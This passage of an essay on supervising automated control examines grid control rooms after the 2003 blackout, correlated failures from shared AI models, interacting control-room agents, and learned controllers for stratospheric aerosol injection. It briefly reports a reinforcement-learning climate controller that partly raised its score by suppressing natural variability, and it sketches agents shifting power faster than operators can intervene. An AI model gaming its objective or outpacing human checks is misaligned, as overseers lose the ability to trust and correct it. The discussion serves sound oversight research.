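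Two automation projects reduced those options or made them harder to use. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes a program introduced at CAISO in 2004 to find the cheapest adjustment to production every five minutes. Its early mistakes were obvious, such as an instruction for 5 million megawatts, roughly a hundred times the state's peak demand. Later mistakes were harder to spot, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions. They learned to get sensible results by deliberately altering the demand forecast they entered, and engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

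The second project automated a day-ahead market with 3,000 pricing points and went into service all at once. It responded faster, but operators took longer to find the cause of a wrong instruction. One complained that the system used every spare megawatt, so that "we have nothing left to help out" without cutting into reserves. Schulman concludes from these cases that automation tends to improve reliability where there are few variables, quick feedback and little variation, and threatens it where prediction depends on experience. His evidence comes from observation and interviews in one control room and includes no measured failure rates.

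Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree less about the 2003 blackout than one might expect. FirstEnergy had no wall map showing which lines were out, and the Task Force thought one might have revealed the outages. A map is an extra safeguard that only informs people, whereas the backup relays acted automatically on a pattern they could misidentify. Perrow's warning applies most strongly to safeguards that act automatically, including a learned controller that can switch lines.

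### Rivers and waterworks

Flood control also has several layers of authority. In the Netherlands, Rijkswaterstaat manages the main rivers and the coast, 21 regional water boards look after local canals, pumps and many of the dikes, and a national centre supplies forecasts and warnings. Prior agreements may require water boards to stop pumping into a shared canal when it is too full.

These water authorities have an easier job than grid operators because water moves slowly and its effects mostly run downstream. A flood wave takes days to travel down the Rhine from Switzerland. The authorities can hold water in a reservoir or a polder, and they can send someone to check a gauge when a reading is doubtful. Power spreads over every available path at once, so one company's switching immediately changes the flows in its neighbours' areas.

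A town waterworks usually has no equivalent of a reliability coordinator. If it adds too little chlorine, a health authority can tell residents to boil their water, but nobody outside the waterworks watches its pumps at night. Because the fault stays in one town, a second control room would add less safety there than on a grid, and taking more water samples by hand might achieve as much for less money.

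On both rivers and grids, the same faulty information can mislead every operator. Authorities along a river may plan from a single forecast, and if it puts the flood peak half a metre too low, they will all be unprepared, however well they talk to one another.

### One model in several control rooms

AI could make that weakness more common, because a few companies supply many of the models. Suppose two control rooms each lose their main software for ten hours a year. If the failures are independent, both will be without it at the same moment for about 40 seconds a year on average:

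10 × 10 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.011 hours

If one of those ten hours comes from a faulty update that reaches both rooms at once, the overlap is about an hour, almost 90 times as long.

Shared forecasts have a similar effect. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, is adopting a Google weather model to predict demand. Its finance chief told Utility Dive that an error of one degree can change demand by about 100 megawatts. Suppose ten utilities each make errors of that size. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the total is typically about 316 megawatts (100 × √10). If all ten use the same model and a one-degree error leads them to underestimate demand, they are short by 1,000 megawatts together, and none of them has power to sell to the others. The real difference would be smaller, because neighbouring utilities have similar weather and their errors are already partly correlated.

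Large errors of this sort have happened, though AI has not been shown to be the cause. *A day-ahead market model for power systems* reports that in 2019 an inaccurate forecast of renewable power was followed by a jump in prices and an imbalance of nearly 6,000 megawatts, which the German operators had to resolve.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether shared algorithms are a problem in general and warn against relying on the analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. They focus on hiring, lending and criminal justice, where they find some of the usual objections weak. Their caution is useful, but it applies less to power grids because power lines, unlike job applications, are physically connected.

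What happened in Ohio is a better argument for sharing information. Control rooms there lost valuable time because they had different limits for the same line and disagreed about which lines were in service. All control rooms should share facts like these. But the calculations that turn those facts into forecasts or recommendations should stay separate, because agreement between two copies of one model proves very little. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that language-model agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability.

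Buying from a second vendor may help less than expected, because different models can fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats this as a separate danger from the failure of one widely used model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and a majority vote among five improved results less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

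Those figures are some reason to choose a second method that works differently, such as a conventional physics-based forecast, although the figures themselves do not apply to weather or power flows. A Google director quoted by Utility Dive said such forecasts do "a pretty good job" for the first 24 to 48 hours, which covers much of what a control room needs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of linked failures among AI agents in actual use. Texas RE (2025), which monitors reliability in the ERCOT area, added AI to its list of regional risks for 2025 but rated it unlikely and moderate. It rated the arrival of large flexible customers likely and major. The risk from AI would be easier to judge if regulators knew which utilities use which systems. New York's commission says the extent of AI in its utilities "remains unclear", and its new inventories would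 be more useful if they named the vendor and version of each model.

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom have a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could affect many firms at once. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), it will probably cover major AI and cloud providers. A similar regime for grids could require a vendor to report which control rooms run the same model, which no customer can learn from its own contract.

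### When agents make the calls

In August 2003, a line in PJM's area went out of service at 14:02, and MISO did not know until one of its operators telephoned PJM at 15:29, 87 minutes later. A program comparing the two coordinators' lists of lines could have found the difference in seconds. This is the strongest argument for letting AI agents exchange data across company boundaries, and they would need only read access.

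*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents inside one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. Control-room agents that can also make agreements belong in the second group. Each company can stop its own agent, but no company controls the whole exchange, and harm may come from the agents' combined actions.

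Suppose company A's agent asks company B's agent to take 200 megawatts off a busy line. B's agent agrees within a second and shifts the flow towards company C. C's line starts to fill up, so its agent asks A's to take the power back. Each request is reasonable, but the agents could repeat this circle dozens of times before an operator could place a phone call. Schulman notes that faster control can make errors smaller and easier to correct, but only if the signals that reveal an error keep pace with the actions. One answer is to make agents wait between agreements for longer than the grid data takes to update, and to cap how much power they may move before a person approves.

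Automation may also leave fewer people to telephone. The useful clues in Ohio came from a nuclear plant operator, a technician at a substation and dispatchers who sounded worried. If an AI agent relying on the stalled alarm system had answered for FirstEnergy, it would probably have given AEP the same wrong answer as the operators did, that there was no problem, but faster. NERC expects the industry to struggle to keep enough skilled staff, which will make such agents attractive for night shifts.

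Tests should therefore include days when the agent's information is bad. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents for power systems, calls for tests with missing data, unavailable tools and rare combinations of failures, because success on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how an agent will handle these conditions. A good first test would be a replay of 14 August with the alarms frozen at 14:14. The agent should notice that AEP's report contradicts its own records and alert a human operator.

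### What an independent second view needs

Data should reach the second control room without passing through the program that room is meant to check. MISO received correct readings from FirstEnergy all afternoon, so this part worked. But MISO's software showed the loss of the first line only as a change in circuit breakers, and staff did not connect that change with the line until the evening. The rooms also need to compare line limits and line status regularly. A test alarm sent to both rooms every minute would be an inexpensive addition. If three in a row failed to arrive, the neighbouring room could call to report that the alarms had failed, which is more useful than reporting an odd reading on one line.

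Two control rooms that use the same **software** could install each update a month apart, so that a new bug would normally appear in one room first. An urgent security fix might not be able to wait, and old bugs would still affect both rooms. The coordinator also needs a second method for the calculations that matter most.

Staff must be able to question a result without relying on the program that produced it. NERC recommends that companies keep their own skilled staff to troubleshoot control systems instead of leaving that to vendors. Staff also need to practise with neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training, and some worked across the hall from each other but kept separate handwritten logs. One log records the loss of alarms at 14:14 and another only at 15:45, although the entries may have been written later.

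Authority has to cover cases where the operator nearest the problem does not believe there is one. If an outside report contradicts the screens, a sensible rule is to suspect the screens until a third source settles the question. FirstEnergy sent someone to the substation at its end of the disputed line at 15:48. If it had done so after AEP's first call at 14:32, it would have had more than 90 minutes before the cascade.

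The coordinator must also be able to order customers cut off before everyone agrees. A mistaken order would do real harm, but the Ohio figures suggest how sure a coordinator needs to be. If harm is proportional to the power lost and both outages last equally long, cutting off 1,500 megawatts to avoid losing 61,800 is worthwhile when the chance of a cascade exceeds:

1,500 ÷ 61,800 ≈ 2.4%

The true threshold was probably lower, since parts of the United States waited four days for power. A coordinator would not know these numbers in advance and would have to act on a rough estimate from earlier studies. Coordinators and operators could practise the decision together in a simulator, with one room's alarms frozen while the other room sees the lines fail. They could then time how long it takes someone to give the order.

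## Supervising automated control of the climate

A controller that regulates the temperature of the whole planet is hard to check in the ways used for a power grid, where operators can ask a neighbouring control room for an independent view and engineers can try out a new controller on a quiet day. Researchers have designed such planetary controllers for stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas forms fine particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. The particles fall out within a few years and remove no carbon dioxide, so someone would have to keep replacing them for as long as the warming they offset would last.

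These controllers run only in climate models. Kushnir (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, that the world has not decided whether to use sunlight reflection. According to Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, six decades of research have not settled whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Gruener's article introduces Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which divides the remaining work into phases separated by gates. The last phase is "monitored cooling", and the earlier phases would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another.

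Others expect it sooner. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) write in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* that a cooling programme "may be imminent", though they give no date. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers.

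### Three targets and four latitudes

The standard controller comes from Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, published in 2017. It is a feedback loop like the one at the chlorine plant, but it acts once a year:

1. The researchers set three targets: the global mean temperature, the temperature difference between north and south, and the difference between the equator and the poles. They used the model's own values for 2020.
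2. They work out a starting schedule. With very high emissions, the model warmed by about 0.06 °C a year. One unit of optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight the particle layer blocks, cooled it by about 5.3 °C. The layer therefore had to thicken by about 0.011 units a year.
3. At the end of each simulated year, the program calculates how far each temperature is from its target.
4. It uses these errors to correct the schedule for the following year.
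5. It converts the corrections into amounts of sulphur dioxide at four latitudes: 30° south, 15° south, 15° north and 30° north. Each correction also affects the other two temperatures, and the calculation allows for that.

The formula in the fourth step has two parts:

correction = kₚ × (this year's error) + kᵢ × (sum of all yearly errors so far)

For the global mean temperature, both constants are 0.028. Suppose this year was 0.1 °C too warm and the errors since the start add up to 0.3 °C. The correction is 0.028 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.3, or about 0.011 units of optical depth, which takes roughly 0.9 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year on top of the scheduled amount.

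The chlorine formula had only the first part, which responds to the present error. The second part corrects small errors that persist. If the planet stays 0.05 °C too warm for ten years, the present error is still 0.05, but the accumulated error has reached 0.5, and the correction keeps growing until the temperature comes down.

Having three targets is meant to avoid side effects that a single target would miss. Earlier simulations that injected particles near the equator tended to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little, even when the global average was right.

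### What the simulations achieved

In the first simulation, which covered 80 years, the global mean temperature typically stayed within about 0.2 °C of its target. Two larger projects then repeated the method many times with slightly different starting conditions, to separate its effects from chance variation in the weather. *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project*, by Tilmes, Richter and colleagues, describes the first project, GLENS. *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, by Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022), describes its successor, ARISE, which uses a more plausible scenario and a newer version of the climate model.

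| | GLENS | ARISE |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 10 |
| Years simulated | 2020–2099 | 2035–2069 |
| Emissions | Very high | Moderate |
| Temperature to hold | That of 2020 | 1.5 °C above pre-industrial |
| Sulphur dioxide in the last year | 52 million tonnes | About 10 million tonnes |
| Main injection sites | 30° north and 30° south | 15° south |

Both controllers held the global average temperature close to its target. In GLENS the target was 288.21 kelvin (about 15 °C) and the average result was 288.24 kelvin. By the end of the century, the sulphur needed each year was about five times the amount Mount Pinatubo put into the stratosphere in 1991.

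Some changes remained because the controllers had no target for them. In ARISE, annual temperatures over most of the globe stayed within 0.5 °C of the goal, but the North Atlantic was too cool. Total rainfall decreased, and northern South America and South Africa were drier while India was wetter. In the first simulation, summers were too cool and winters too warm because the targets were annual averages.

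The last row of the table matters most for supervision. The two controllers had the same kinds of targets and the same four latitudes, but they put most of the sulphur in different places. Richter and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the newer model and how much from the lower emissions. An operator who saw a controller favour 15° south would have trouble telling from these simulations whether it was right. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, have since compared injection strategies in two separately developed models, a test that Kravitz and colleagues had wanted but could not carry out.

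### Learned climate controllers

The controller in GLENS and ARISE is simple enough for an engineer to work out its next step on paper. *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a neural network. Every month the network received the climate model's temperatures and balance of rainfall and evaporation, and set the amount of particles in seven latitude bands. It started at random and scored higher the closer the climate stayed to its target. Its best result came after 34 training runs of 30 years each, and beat the best arrangement with a constant, uniform layer of particles.

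When cooling began only after the planet had already warmed, the network applied about 50% more cooling at first and then cut back, which overcomes the ocean's slow response. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and other researchers had independently found the same effect. Quan and colleagues have not yet compared the network with the standard controller, and they warn that people may find such strategies hard to understand. They scored the network on five-year averages to keep it from improving its score by suppressing natural climate variability, but it still did so slightly in one of three tasks.

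Training took about 1,000 simulated years of trial and error on a much simplified planet, where carbon dioxide doubled all at once and the particles did not drift. Nobody could train a controller by trial and error on the real climate, so it would have to learn in a model and would carry over the model's mistakes, like a chlorine controller trained in a faulty simulator.

Dubey and colleagues instead used a climate model that can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result. They warmed the model's oceans by 4 °C and let an optimiser choose how much to cool five bands of ocean every eight days. It removed about 92 percent of the resulting warming on land. The same cooling pattern worked in two other models, both partly or wholly built with machine learning. The set-up was idealised because the optimiser changed the ocean's temperature directly, without having to use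 particles to cool it.

An operator who checks only the average warming on land might approve a harmful plan. In one comparison, two versions of the optimiser removed about the same share of that warming. The first, whose only goal was to reduce the average, cooled the equator heavily and dried it out. The second aimed for the right temperature in each place, and rainfall largely recovered too.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced the changing eight-day settings with their long-run averages, and the results were as good, within the margin of chance. If that held for real injections, operators could supervise a fixed pattern that fits on one sheet of paper instead of a network's monthly decisions.

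### Sixteen years to notice an error

An operator could compare the planet's temperature with the target, but the temperature also varies naturally from year to year. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and the controller keeps the planet 0.05 °C too warm. Averaging over several years reduces the uncertainty:

standard error = 0.1 ÷ √(number of years)

A common rule is to take an error seriously once it is twice its standard error. Here the standard error must fall to 0.025, which requires 16 years of data because the square root of the number of years must be 4. Even then, the measured error would exceed twice its standard error only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, the operator would need about 32 years of data.

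The calculation also treats the years as independent, but warm years tend to follow warm years, partly because the ocean stores heat. If the correlation between successive years is 0.3, the figure rises from 16 years to about 30.

GLENS contains an error of this kind. Its average temperature was 0.03 °C above the target, while the runs differed from each other by about 0.13 °C in any one year. The researchers could measure the 0.03 °C error because they had 20 runs of 80 years each. An operator controlling the real climate would have only one run and, by the same formula, would need about 75 years to detect the error, assuming each year's temperature is independent of the others.

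An error of 0.03 °C would hardly matter, but rainfall is more variable and people depend on it directly. *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors* (Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple climate model in which the Indian monsoon varies by about 10 percent from year to year. In the model, cooling only the northern hemisphere weakened the monsoon by 7 percent on average, which would take about eight years to detect. Injections at the equator weakened it by 2.2 percent, which would take more than 80 years to detect.

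The time condition for effective oversight is therefore not met at the first step, because noticing the problem can take longer than an operator's career. The controller can respond before anyone has established that an error is real, and its accumulated-error term would start to correct a steady error of 0.05 °C within a few years. But it can't correct a bias in the temperature record itself, and it doesn't respond to changes in the monsoon unless someone makes the monsoon a target.

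Operators could notice some faults before the temperature changes by checking earlier steps. They would know how much sulphur dioxide the aircraft had released, and instruments could measure whether the particle layer was as thick as expected. They would also hear about a volcanic eruption at once. In the simulations by Määttänen and colleagues, the controllers reacted to an eruption only after the temperature had dropped, so an operator could help by telling the controller about it earlier.

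Someone without access to the injection records would have a harder time. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a program to tell apart five strategies with the same global temperature target by their effects on temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The program could identify them reliably only after 8 to 14 years, and never from global temperature alone. These results are probably optimistic for the real world, because the program learned from labelled examples in the same climate model it was tested on.

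Researchers can run a climate model over the same decades with and without the particles and compare the results, but they cannot do this with the real climate. If a drought struck East Africa in the fifth year of a real programme, scientists could only use climate models to estimate whether the rain would have come without the particles. Those models might be the same ones used to design the controller, in which case they would share its errors.

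### When the off switch is dangerous

An operator who distrusts the learned controller at a chlorine plant can switch to the old formula. But switching off a climate controller and grounding its aircraft would cause termination shock, the return of the warming that the aircraft's particles had offset. If the particles offset 1 °C and two-thirds of that returned within ten years, the world would warm by almost 0.7 °C in a decade, nearly three times as fast as it has recently. By the end of the GLENS simulations, the particles were offsetting about 5 °C.

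A sensible fallback would therefore keep the injections going at last year's level while people investigated. Even with the very high emissions in GLENS, holding the injections constant would let the planet warm by only about 0.06 °C a year, or about 0.12 °C during a two-year investigation. If people then decided to end the programme, they could reduce the injections over decades. Such a fallback needs spare aircraft, a second supply of sulphur and a budget that would continue after a change of government.

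A second operator with its own fleet could also reduce the shock. Määttänen and colleagues simulated two countries, each with its own controller and no communication between them. When one country stopped injecting for 20 years, the other's controller raised its injections to the maximum, and the temperature rose only about 0.5 °C above the target. When the first country resumed, it needed to inject less than before because the second was still injecting at nearly full capacity.

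Repeated interruptions were worse. In one scenario the two countries took turns stopping for ten years, and the planet ended up about 1 °C too warm. In another, each country stopped for five years whenever its hemisphere was more than 0.1 °C too cool. That threshold is about the size of the natural variation, so chance alone could trigger a stop. Temperatures swung by nearly 1 °C and the countries missed their target by 0.5 °C.

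The second scenario in effect simulates bad overrides, in which a government sees a cold year, concludes that the controller has gone too far and intervenes. Määttänen and colleagues describe their scenarios as highly idealised, and a real government would probably have better advice. But voters might well lose patience with the controller after a few unusual years.

### How well do people manage slow systems?

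Experiments on slow systems with delays give little support for letting experienced people adjust the injections themselves. One could argue for doing so if the controller might be wrong and its errors are hard to see.

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draw the emissions that would stabilise the carbon dioxide in the air. The amount in the air works like the water in a bathtub, which stops rising only when no more flows in than drains out. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 5 drain out, cutting the inflow to 8 still lets the bath fill by 3 litres a minute. 84 percent of the students drew curves that broke this rule, and many assumed that the level would stabilise if emissions did.

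Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) describes a related mistake in a business game. Players managed stocks of beer, and their orders took weeks to arrive. They tended to forget what they had already ordered, so they ordered again and ended up with far too much. Their costs were on average about ten times the lowest achievable. A climate operator could make a similar mistake by raising the injections again before the first increase had taken full effect.

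Professionals make such mistakes too. Erling Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fishing sector, to manage a simulated fish stock. Competition between fleets often causes overfishing, so Moxnes gave each participant sole rights to the stock. They still built fleets about 60 percent too large on average. The stock declined slowly, and by the time participants could tell from their catches that they had too many boats, they had already paid for them. In later experiments with simulated reindeer herds, participants tended to let the herd overgraze the slow-growing lichen it lived on.

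In *The Logic of Failure*, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes an experiment in which 12 participants had almost unlimited power to improve the lives of farmers and herders in Tanaland, a simulated region with many connected parts. Most improved medical care and increased the food supply at first, but the population then grew faster than the food supply, and famine followed. Dörner found that participants often dealt with the most obvious problem and neglected the side effects of their solution. In another experiment, people had to set the temperature of a cold store by hand after its thermostat failed. The temperature responded with a delay, and many people kept turning the dial before their last change had taken full effect.

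These participants had little time, whereas a climate programme would have a large staff who could test each decision in models first. The participants also controlled the system themselves rather than supervising a controller, so the experiments apply most directly to overrides and to manual operation after a failure. In those cases, agreeing on rules beforehand, such as a limit on how much anyone may change the injections in one year, would be safer than relying on anyone's intuition about how the climate will respond.

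### Who would be the operator?

A power company appoints its operators, and a government can hold the company to account, but nobody has comparable authority over the climate of every country. Someone would also have to choose the target, run the aircraft and the controller, check the results independently, and decide when to override the controller.

One proposal is for a single international body, perhaps under the United Nations, to do most of this. It could coordinate the injections and avoid conflicts between controllers, but countries would first have to agree on a temperature, and Russia and Bangladesh, for example, might want different ones. A 2024 attempt to have the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group only to study the subject failed.

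A coalition of willing states could act sooner, but countries outside it would live with the results and have no vote. Määttänen and colleagues mention a third idea, in which countries agree once on the maximum cooling and on each country's share of the work, for example according to its past emissions. Each would then run its own programme, so no central authority would be needed and one country's withdrawal would matter less. However, the countries' controllers could work against each other, and the initial agreement would be as hard to reach as any other.

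Frank Biermann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Solar Geoengineering* that today's international institutions cannot control the technology fairly, inclusively and effectively, and that poorer countries in particular would have too little say. They want governments to agree not to use it, not to fund its development and not to allow outdoor experiments. Supporters of research reply that a ban would leave the world ignorant of the technology if warming became severe, and that some country might act anyway. How likely that is remains disputed. A researcher's findings in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) suggest that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature.

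Recent events lend some weight to the objection about legitimacy. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that governance is lagging and that states and companies increasingly appear to want a strategic advantage. Researchers, advocates and funders discussed climate intervention at a meeting in Iceland that Heatmap called "closed-door" in the title of its article, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). European policymakers can at least rehearse the decisions and test possible arrangements with the four scenarios, set in 2036, in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026).

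Even a body that everyone accepted would have to settle how many people could stop the programme. Giving every country a veto seems fair, but it could make a sudden stop almost certain. If 190 countries could each halt the injections, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%

With ten countries it would still be about 10 percent a year. A veto makes more sense before the programme starts, when doing nothing causes no termination shock. Once the programme was running, a single country might have the right to demand an investigation or a freeze at last year's level, but a reduction would need broad agreement and would have to be spread over a minimum number of years. The opposite rule would suit a storm barrier, where starting a closure should be easy.

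Whoever was in charge of the programme, a separate body should publish in advance which results would count as failure, then check the results using its own measurements and climate model. Otherwise any government could cite the next unusual summer as a reason to stop the programme or to continue it.

### Leaving people out on purpose

All these proposals assume that people should supervise the machine. Bradley Cantrell, Laura Martin and Erle Ellis (2017) considered leaving it unsupervised in *Designing Autonomy*, a thought experiment about nature conservation. Keeping a place wild now often takes constant human work, such as removing invasive plants and sowing native ones, which arguably makes it less wild. So they imagined a "wildness creator", a deep-learning system that would look after a landscape without direct human intervention.

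A human operator would defeat the purpose of a system meant to keep land wild without human direction. If a ranger could overrule it whenever a meadow turned into scrub, the landscape would gradually reflect the ranger's taste. Even without the ranger, people still have to select the site, define what the system should treat as wild and build the machines. A mistake in that definition could go uncorrected for decades because nobody would be allowed to intervene.

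Leaving an automated system alone is easier to accept if its site has a boundary. People could let it manage the scrub inside and still measure the water that flows out, watch for fires near the edge and cut the power if either became dangerous. A climate controller has no such boundary, since everyone lives inside the system it regulates.
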